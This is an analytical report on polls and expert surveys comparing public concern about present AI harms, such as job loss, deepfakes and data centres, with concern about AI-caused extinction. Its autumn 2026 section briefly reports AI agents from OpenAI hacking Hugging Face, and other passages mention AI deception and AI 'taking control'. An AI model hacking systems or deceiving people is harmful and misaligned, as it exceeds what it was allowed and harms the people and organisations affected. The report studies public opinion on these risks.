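Another 2023 question from the AI Policy Institute compared future and present dangers more directly. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 46% of 1,118 voters preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats" and 22% on "weaker known near term threats", while about a third chose neither. This is weak evidence, because few people would choose to focus on a threat described as weaker. The options also differ in how strong the threat is, how well people understand it and how soon it arrives, so the result can't show which of these mattered. Someone who wants action on job loss might consider it powerful, known and near, and neither option describes such a threat.

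Researchers at the University of Queensland and Ready Research surveyed 1,141 adults in Australia between 18 January and 5 February 2024. Their Survey Assessing Risks from AI asked people both to rate harms and to choose between them. When rating 14 possible harms, Australians were most concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Job losses, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked near the top. Surveillance and bias ranked last.

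On the choice question, respondents picked three priorities for the Australian government. Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes was the most popular. At least a quarter also picked each of these:

- requiring safety audits before release
- making AI companies liable for harm
- preventing human extinction
- reducing job losses
- making sure people know when AI has produced content

This result doesn't show that people generally worry more about large-scale risks than about present harms. Large-scale risks easily outranked bias, but bias ranks low in almost every poll. It was the lowest of the 15 harms that YouGov listed in 2026, and only three Harvard students mentioned it. Job loss worries people more than bias does, and on the rating question Australians put it among their leading concerns, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The top item is also very broad, since an "untrustworthy"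 AI could be one that seizes power or one that gives bad medical advice.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2025 with 933 Australians. In the results described by Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, respondents weighed safety against benefits, not one harm against another. 72% thought the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The AI Policy Institute found something similar in an American poll about President Biden's executive order on AI, where 71% thought it more important to restrict dangerous capabilities and 15% thought it more important to widen access and lower prices. Someone who fears only unemployment could give the cautious answer to the innovation question, so the answers to it don't show which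 harm people fear most.

### Why the two sets of polls disagree

None of the surveys in which present harms came first made people choose between a present harm and extinction. Anthropic let people select as many fears as they liked, Harvard students wrote their own answers, and Politico asked about buildings. The polls in which catastrophe came first did make people choose, but between possible government actions. Neither group of polls therefore provides evidence that would contradict the other, and most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions.

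**Fearing something is different from wanting the government to prevent it.** Dana, the invented translator, thinks job loss is much more likely than extinction but wants the government to tackle extinction first. Other people might give the same answers because they think no government can stop automation, or because they see losing a job as a personal misfortune and a biological attack as clearly the government's responsibility.

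The 2025 Australian survey shows how much answers can depend on the purpose of the question. When the researchers asked what stops people from using AI, the most common answer was privacy, at 57%. Privacy may well be the main reason not to upload a medical record, but it isn't necessarily what a government should worry about most.

Even so, asking about government doesn't automatically lead people to put catastrophe first. Anthropic asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas of AI, and a majority wanted more than a minimal role only in privacy and child safety. People rated each area separately, and the areas were broad topics such as national security, not outcomes to prevent. The wording and the list must still account for part of the result.

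**"Catastrophic outcomes" covers much more than extinction.** The winning goal in California named biological terrorism and cyberattacks, which are things people do with AI and could be terrible without threatening the species. Preventing extinction, listed as a separate goal, scored 10 points lower, about level with safety audits. Anthropic's respondents also cited terrorism and criminal use more often than rogue AI, and Quinnipiac found a similar preference in September 2026 when it made people choose between human misuse and autonomous AI. The two sets of polls agree fairly well that the public worries more about catastrophe caused by people using AI than by AI alone.

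A vague option also has an advantage over a specific one because it can cover more kinds of worry. Someone worried about fake videos might choose the goal of preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" because they consider an election stolen with deepfakes dangerous, while someone who fears a virus is unlikely to choose "reducing job losses" for that reason.

Anthropic listed harms, while the Australian researchers listed priorities that mixed harms with remedies such as audits and legal liability. A respondent who thinks audits are the best protection against catastrophe could use one of three picks on audits, and another who wants compensation for workers might use one on liability. Some of the support for preventing each harm was probably counted under a remedy, and it is impossible to tell which harm lost more support.

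**The polls' sponsors have an interest in the results.** At its launch, the AI Policy Institute noted that much of the public discussion was about jobs, and said it would concentrate on policies to prevent catastrophe and extinction. It was open about wanting to "gauge and shape public opinion". Such an organisation would hope for a poll that ranks catastrophe first. The money for the 2024 Australian survey came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which belongs to a philanthropic movement that treats extinction risk as a leading cause.

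It is harder to tell which result would have suited Anthropic. Critics accuse AI companies of talking up extinction to distract from present harms, but a company with that aim would have little reason to publicise a survey in which rogue AI came last. The ranking arguably also suits a firm that doesn't want customers to see its product as a threat to civilisation. The Harvard survey is easier to judge, because two of its four writers belonged to the university's AI Safety Student Team and it did not find the widespread fear of extinction they may have hoped for.

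Sponsors seem more likely to influence results through what they ask than through whom they ask. YouGov did the interviewing for both Anthropic and the AI Policy Institute's question about powerful and weaker threats, so a difference between polling companies can't explain their different results. The institute publishes its full wording, so readers can see that the question included the word "weaker". Even after discounting for wording and sponsorship, the California result is the best evidence that people can put preventing extinction ahead of ordinary policy goals when asked to choose directly, though it comes from one state in 2023 and an advocacy group wrote the list of goals.

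### How experts rank the same harms

Specialists don't agree on an order either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons. Saeri and Noetel also worked on the Australian public survey. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design.

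The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that governments and companies take no extra precautions. These five came out as the most severe:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% |
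| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The differences in average severity are tiny, with false information, a present harm, 0.05 points behind dangerous capabilities. It is further behind on the chance of catastrophe, but the definition of catastrophe was broad. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. None of the percentages is an estimate of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

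The order changed when the experts had to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Of the experts, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% picked concentration of power, and 22.1% picked disinformation and influence. The share was 21.6% for both dangerous capabilities and the "loss of consensus reality", meaning that people no longer share a common set of facts. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. This may be because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Outside their own field, they may have answered more like members of the public, who also put overreliance high.

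Split votes may also have affected the experts' list. Disinformation and the loss of consensus reality are closely related, and some experts probably picked both. The share who picked at least one of them must be between 22.1% and 43.7%. That share would be higher than the share for weapons and cyberattacks unless more than three-quarters of the experts who chose one had also chosen the other. If the researchers had offered a single option for damage to public knowledge, it might well have come first.

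Job loss, the leading fear in Anthropic's survey, was not among the experts' five most common picks. The nearest item on their list was "inequality and unemployment". But when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%, slightly above the 9% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. They thought precautions would roughly halve the danger from conflicting goals. One expert argued that inequality is already deeply rooted in economic and social systems, and that AI could worsen it by eliminating some jobs while enriching the people who own and control the technology.

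## Where AI ranks among everything the public cares about

The polls described so far mostly compared AI harms with each other. But someone can be very concerned about both deepfakes and extinction and still spend far more time worrying about rent. To find out how common that is, pollsters have to ask about AI alongside other national problems, or other things that could end humanity.

### Expecting extinction without making AI a top issue

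The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and didn't list AI. Subtraction gives the other groups, in percent of all voters:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
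| Think extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Don't think it likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Only about 2% of voters, or some 60 people in the sample, both thought AI would probably end humanity and ranked it as a top issue. Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue, at about 7% ($2/27$) compared with about 5% ($4/73$). If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be $0.27 \times 0.06$, or 1.6%, which also rounds to 2%.

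These shares are uncertain because, with rounding, the true overlap could be between 1% and 3%. Even at 3%, almost nine in ten voters who expected extinction put two other issues ahead of AI.

The Argument's headline goes too far in claiming that the 25% "don't care". Voters could pick only two issues, so one who ranks AI third looks the same as one who never thinks about it. Dana, the invented translator, ranks job loss from AI third, after rent and health care, and would be among the 94% who didn't pick AI. The 6% who did pick it could have had any worry about AI, so some may have been thinking of jobs rather than extinction.

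Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that a danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. They noted that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already use AI most. That fits their argument, but most voters work in neither industry, so seeing harm in the news may be enough to make a danger feel real. Manufacturing also lost jobs to machines and foreign competition long before modern AI, which could explain voters' views on that industry just as well.

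Voters who expect AI to cause human extinction may also think it is a long way off. From an April 2023 survey, the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). When YouGov asked that month without a time limit, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. A voter who expects extinction in 40 years could reasonably vote on health care this year, although many people would consider the death of their grandchildren urgent no matter how far off it was.

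### Daily worry and other threats to humanity

To avoid the ambiguity of YouGov's question about concern, Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried day to day about the negative effects of AI on their own lives and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In YouGov's polls that month, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

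Rethink Priorities didn't ask the same question about other subjects, so we can't compare the 72% with worry about anything else. Perhaps most people also worry only a little about nuclear war or climate change on an ordinary day. In the survey, people who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more, and this link was stronger than the link between worry and expecting extinction. Elsey and Moss suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may think about it more because they can prepare for it. They also noted that a general expectation of harm covers many fears at once, which alone could explain the stronger link.

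In the same survey, people chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list that included AI. Nuclear war came first, with an estimated 42%, followed by climate change. AI came last of the five named causes at 4%, behind asteroid impact and a pandemic, which 8% chose. Six percent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats, who were much more likely to choose climate change.

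More people took extinction by AI seriously than the 4% who chose it as the most likely cause. Someone who gives nuclear war a 15% chance and AI a 14% chance will choose nuclear war. Since 22% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, at least 18% of adults must have held that view and still chosen another cause. YouGov's respondents rated each cause separately and also put nuclear weapons first and AI behind asteroids, so AI's low position wasn't just a result of making people choose one cause.

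Rethink Priorities interviewed 2,444 people through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and adjusted the results to match the adult population. The interviews took place more than a month before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so they are good evidence of public opinion before most of the publicity but weak evidence of what people think in late 2026.

### Worry that attaches to older issues

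Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) found the same combination of high concern and low priority for present harms. The foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to take AI more seriously, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

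Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, explain the combination by arguing that most people see AI as one of several social, economic and technological changes that make life less secure, which the paper calls a "grievance complex", rather than as a separate problem. A worker who fears automation may think of it as a worry about unemployment, and a parent who distrusts chatbots may think of it as a worry about children or mental health.

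Ranking questions may understate how much AI's effects matter to people. War and unemployment are problems, whereas AI is a technology that can contribute to several problems, so a single worry can fit more than one item on the list. If someone who fears losing their job to AI picks "unemployment", their answer isn't counted as concern about AI.

The survey supports the explanation only indirectly. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects, and Trippenbach and colleagues connect this with other research in which poorer people trusted institutions less and felt more aggrieved. But poorer people might worry more about AI because losing a job would hurt them more. Unemployment also ranked high among public worries long before anyone blamed AI for it. To test the explanation, researchers could ask people who name unemployment or mental health as a worry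 what they think is causing it, and count how many mention AI.

Other signs suggest that people worry about more than the number of jobs. When Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, American unemployment was a low 4.2%, and people in their focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable. In the survey, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Gizmodo reported a similar mood among American voters in spring 2026, with 64% in one poll agreeing that things in America are "rigged for the elite". AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in that poll, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

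Focus groups also suggested why concern about jobs may not turn into political pressure. Trippenbach and colleagues report that participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Worry about relationships was strongest among parents. Of the parents surveyed, 52% worried about their child becoming friends with an AI and 69% about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Internet searches roughly indicate which subjects people think of without a pollster's prompting, and they suggest that harm to children can get attention quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when the press reported on suicides linked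 to AI, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. However, people may search more out of curiosity than worry, and a small number of people could have caused the rise.

### A poll in which AI ranked high

A survey published in June 2026 seems to contradict all of this. Public First, a British research company, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. It came ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between powerful countries.

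The Argument interviewed its 3,008 voters that same month or just before, so a sudden change in opinion probably doesn't explain the gap between 6% and more than 33%. The gap more likely comes from the different questions. The Argument asked voters for their top issues now, when prices or a war may matter more to them than anything else. Public First asked about the next five years, and many people who think AI will matter a great deal by 2031 wouldn't vote on it today.

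The share of people who pick AI also depends on how many concerns they can choose. The Argument allowed two. GZERO Media doesn't give Public First's limit, so that poll's figure is hard to interpret. If the list had 15 concerns, AI would be about average if people picked five (an average of 33% per concern) and far above average if they picked two (13%). AI's position ahead of immigration is more informative, because the same limit applied to both.

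"AI development" is also a broader phrase than "the risks of AI". GZERO Media reports that people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most likely to expect AI to improve society. Some may have picked AI development because they want their country to keep up. In the United States and Canada, where the balance of opinion was most negative, people who picked it were probably worried about AI.

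Timing could explain more of the difference from the Seismic Foundation's survey, which took place a year earlier. Public First's survey covered the same five countries and ten others, so comparing results for only those five would remove the effect of the different mix of countries. It would not show how much of the remaining difference came from the extra year and how much from the different question.

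People described fears of both kinds of harm to Public First. The most common included losing jobs to AI, losing human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Catastrophic fears were more prominent than in the open-ended survey of Harvard students, though answering questions about AI for a long time may lead people to think about its future power.

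### Whether AI decided votes in the 2026 midterms

Polls around the American midterms of November 2026 differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters said that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling company Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last at 1%, its founder Brent Buchanan told a panel described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also put the share at over half, though the networks have shared exit polls in past elections, so the two results may come from the same interviews.

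The figures are compatible because a voter can call prices, health care, the war with Iran and data centres all major factors, but can name only one as the most important. The 56% shows that voters were thinking about AI's infrastructure, at least once someone asked, but not that any of them would have voted differently if the subject had never come up.

Voters clearly ranked other issues above AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in Gallup's polling just before the election. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reported that voters in NBC's exit polls were also most concerned about the economy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in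 certain local races and ballot measures.

*It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued the opposite. It pointed out that 3% was far more than in 2024, when practically nobody would have named data centres. It also argued that anger about data centres was feeding anger about the cost of living, because voters' main worry was that the buildings would raise electricity prices. As in the Seismic Foundation's explanation, AI gets its political force from an older issue. But Americans had plenty of other reasons to be angry about prices, so a vote about the cost of living isn't necessarily a vote about data centres.

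The Democrats' large victory doesn't settle the question either. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed it partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. An exit poll by Hart Research for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground-state voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue, so their advantage on data centres isn't evidence that the issue won them the election.

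CBS found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. But when large majorities oppose data centres and Democrats win easily, that would probably be true even if the two were unrelated. It is more telling that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, and they still mostly voted Republican.

Campaign advertising is similarly hard to interpret. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Semafor attributed the figure to an analysis whose source it did not name. Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so voters saw little difference between them on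 that issue. Another possibility is that Democrats used the subject most in races they were already likely to lose.

Local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters wanted, because people voted on the subject itself. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where, according to Mills, voters rejected a review requirement. These places weren't a random sample of the country, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people already object to a project. But the results fit a national Gallup poll from the spring, in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% strongly opposed it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

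Voters can thus act decisively when a question about AI is put to them, even if AI hardly affects their choice of senator. Similarly, AI ranked last among the things that drove votes in Cygnal's poll, but when the company asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Electricity bills, jobs, children or catastrophe

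Electricity bills are the best-supported explanation for the votes against data centres. They were the most common worry when Politico and Issues & Insights asked people what they disliked about the buildings. Politicians could also copy Abigail Spanberger, who won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia after linking high bills to a promise to make data centres "pay their fair share", GZERO Media reported.

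People's concerns went beyond bills. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" and said nobody really worked there, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought objections about electricity and water were reasonable, but that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" but felt the world was slipping out of their control.

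The evidence about jobs consists mostly of conversations. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared spending years learning a trade, and going into debt for it, only for AI to eliminate the jobs. Persily heard the same fear from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. These worries were evidently real, but neither man could say how many votes they changed. They also overlap with concern about the economy, which came first in the polls, so some voters who named the economy may have had AI in mind.

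There is even less evidence that worries about children or catastrophe affected how people voted. On the same panel, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but wanted much broader regulation. His remark was about which laws to pass first and doesn't show that parents voted on the issue. Persily raised existential risk, but only to argue that existing liability law couldn't deal with it. A vote against a data centre would look the same whether the voter feared human extinction or was worried about the electricity bill.

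## How both worries have moved since 2023

Under the distraction hypothesis, concern about present harms should fall when concern about extinction rises. Testing this requires polls that repeat the same questions in the same words. Such long-run data is rare for AI, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*. Existing series are short and mostly American, often with a year or more between polls.

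### Extinction

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race:

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46 |
| Late 2024 | 36 |
| March 2025 | 37 |
| June 2025 | 43 |
| April 2026 | 45 |

Concern fell by about 10 points to 37%, then recovered to 45%, with most of the recovery happening by June 2025. Two polls of this size would rarely differ by more than about 6 points by chance, so both the fall and the recovery were probably real.

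The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement a few weeks after the first reading. If the statement raised concern, the increase had disappeared by late 2024. The distraction hypothesis therefore became prominent shortly before worry about extinction fell. If people can worry only so much, they should then have had more worry left for present harms.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Liberals are perhaps three in ten American adults, so their 19-point rise would add nearly 6 points to the national figure, bringing it to a little over 50% if everyone else answered as in 2023. This is a rough estimate, since moderates may have moved as well.

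The comparison is between groups, not individuals. People choose their own ideological label, and some who called themselves liberal in 2023 may not have done so in 2026, but this seems unlikely to explain all 19 points.

Party politics probably accounts for some of the split. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), and Democrats and Republicans gave different answers in several polls that autumn:

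- In the ABC News poll, which the network ran with the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.
- 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
- In a Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

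If conservatives followed the same news about AI and became no more worried, the news can't be the whole reason for the rise among liberals. Conservatives might also have found the news alarming but Trump reassuring, so that the two effects cancelled out. Either way, many liberals who told YouGov they were concerned may have been expressing distrust of the government's approach to AI along with a view about extinction.

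### Job loss

Americans have also become gloomier about jobs. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and by June 2026 that had risen to 71%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows a faster change. The share who thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who expected more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%. Semafor reported that nearly eight in ten told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to increase them.

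These questions measured expectations. Quinnipiac came closer to measuring concern when it asked employed people how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete. It first did so in May 2023, so the results can go alongside YouGov's extinction series (in percent):

| | Spring 2023 | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | 46 | 37 | 45 |
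| Workers concerned about their own job becoming obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 24 | 21 | 30 |
| Adults expecting fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | 56 | 70 |
| Adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | – | 44 | 55 |

Concern about extinction and workers' concern about their own jobs were both lowest in 2025 and higher a year later. This suggests that people don't divide a fixed amount of worry about AI between the two, since concern about jobs would then have been highest when concern about extinction was lowest. The dip in job concern from 24% to 21% is small enough to be chance, but the later rise to 30% is less likely to be.

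Three readings from two pollsters, one of whom asked only workers, are thin evidence, but responses to Gallup's polls with Bentley University also became more negative at about the same time. Semafor reported that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before getting worse in 2026, when nearly four in ten people said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the same year, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. People may have come to dislike AI in general, and so reported more concern about whichever harm a pollster named.

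In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, and the other 7 came from people who had not given an answer. Few people had lacked an opinion on jobs, so most of the 14-point rise in the share expecting fewer jobs came from people who would earlier have expected more jobs or no difference.

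Personal experience doesn't explain the overall rise in pessimism very well. The share of respondents who had researched a topic with AI rose from 37% to 51%, but the share who told Quinnipiac that AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot was 21% in both years.

### Misinformation

YouGov has also repeated its question about deepfakes. The share who were very concerned was 58% in March 2025 and 63% in both June 2025 and April 2026. Over the same 13 months, the share who were very concerned about extinction rose from 14% to 18%. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, but there is no sign that one worry was replacing the other.

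If people who were "somewhat concerned" are included, however, concern about deepfakes fell from 85% to 81%, while concern about extinction rose from 37% to 45%. The fall is weak evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from deepfakes, because it is within the margin of error, particularly as only about two-thirds of respondents rated deepfakes in 2026. Concern about deepfakes was also so widespread by 2025 that it had little room to grow, so these figures are poorly suited to showing whether it would have risen without the talk of extinction.

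### Autumn 2026 as a natural test

General pessimism about AI seems to have been steady from early to mid-2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next 10 years when it asked in February and March, and 39% in June and July. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, who made up most of the respondents, pessimism fell by 1.4 points on average, a change that could easily be chance. Opinion on a more specific issue changed quickly over the same months, with opposition to new data centres nearby rising from 49% to 61%.

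News about catastrophe then became much more prominent. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

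These events work as a natural test, meaning that something outside the researchers' control drew people's attention to one of the two worries. If warnings of extinction strongly distract people, concern about jobs should have dropped that autumn. The test works only if concern about extinction actually rose, and most of the polls can't show this because they used new questions:

| Poll | Strongest answers | Including milder answers |
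|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026 | 18% very concerned | 45% at least somewhat concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 37% "significant" risk or "almost certain" | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, 9–13 October | 33% high risk | – |

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the figures for the Politico poll, in which the company Public First interviewed 2,064 adults. The shares giving the strongest answers were surprisingly similar across the three autumn polls, at between 33% and 38%. These are about twice YouGov's April figure, which may suggest, but does not prove, that serious worry about extinction doubled over the summer.

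The wording of the questions could explain much of that difference. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac University asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and someone can agree with that while thinking humanity will probably be fine. Politico and ABC asked about the size of a risk, and a person may call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk because the stakes are great. The best evidence of a real increase is YouGov's comparison of liberals' views with their views in 2023, but it can't show how much of the rise happened after the summer.

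Worry about job loss was still high in October, when 65% of adults told ABC News there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Majorities in every age, party and income group saw a high risk to jobs. Majorities of adults also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), and greater economic inequality (54%). KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) gives a sample of 2,545 and a margin of error of 2 points, which is far smaller than the gap between jobs and extinction.

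The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September using a probability panel. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported each goal, although 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. People rated the goals separately, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose, but wanting control over AI hadn't stopped them from wanting protection for workers.

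One respondent, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, had both worries. He worried most about losing jobs, including his own, to "a train of self-driving trucks" on the interstate (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and thought people related to it.

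CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that people were also concerned about AI taking jobs.

There is no sign that concern about jobs collapsed, but a modest fall is possible, because there are no spring results for the same questions. If 70% would have told ABC News in May that the risk to jobs was high, October's 65% would be a decline.

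Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who thought it would was 55% in March and 53% in September, a difference that could be chance. If fear of extinction were strongly distracting people from present harms, this figure should have fallen noticeably, because harm to daily life mostly means present harms. The question isn't a perfect substitute for one about jobs, though. Someone who had started to fear extinction might count that as harm to their daily life, which would hide a fall in other worries.

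The events of that summer also make the test harder to interpret. When AI agents break into a company's computers, they cause present harm and also give people a reason to fear losing control of AI. Hacking came first among the risks on ABC News's list. The same news could therefore have raised both kinds of concern directly and offset any distraction.

In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction really believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products, a suspicion that critics of the 2023 statement had also voiced. People who regard extinction warnings as advertising are less likely to be distracted by them, so the warnings would have to distract other people more for the effect to show up in a national poll.

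People mostly wanted AI companies to slow down. When Politico offered two options, 48% chose pausing development and 31% chose continuing it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% preferred a slowdown and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Fear of job loss could explain these answers just as well as fear of extinction.

### Why a trend cannot prove cause

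Two worries can rise together even when one limits the growth of the other. Suppose a wave of layoffs would have raised concern about jobs by 15 points, but warnings about extinction reduced the rise to 10. A pollster would see both worries growing and might conclude that the warnings hadn't distracted people from jobs, even though they had removed a third of the increase. To detect the effect, the pollster would need to know how much concern about jobs would have risen that year without the warnings.

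The trends could also seem to support the distraction hypothesis when it is wrong. If concern about jobs fell because employment improved, and extinction happened to be in the news that month, the two lines would cross as the hypothesis predicts.

The trends can still show how much distraction is plausible. Let $\Delta E$ be the change in concern about extinction, $\Delta J$ the change in concern about jobs, and $b$ the number of points of job concern that each extra point of extinction concern removes. Everything else that affects concern about jobs must then have added

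$$a = \Delta J + b\,\Delta E.$$

Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, extinction concern rose by 8 points and workers' concern about their own jobs rose by 9. If every point of extinction concern had come out of concern about jobs ($b = 1$), other causes would have had to add 17 points. Workers' concern would then have gone from 21% to 38% in a year if extinction concern hadn't risen, which is possible but would have been a remarkable jump. If $b$ is only 0.25, other causes would have had to add 11 points instead of 9, a difference nobody could detect from the polls. The trends are therefore fairly good evidence against complete displacement, but almost no evidence against a small effect.

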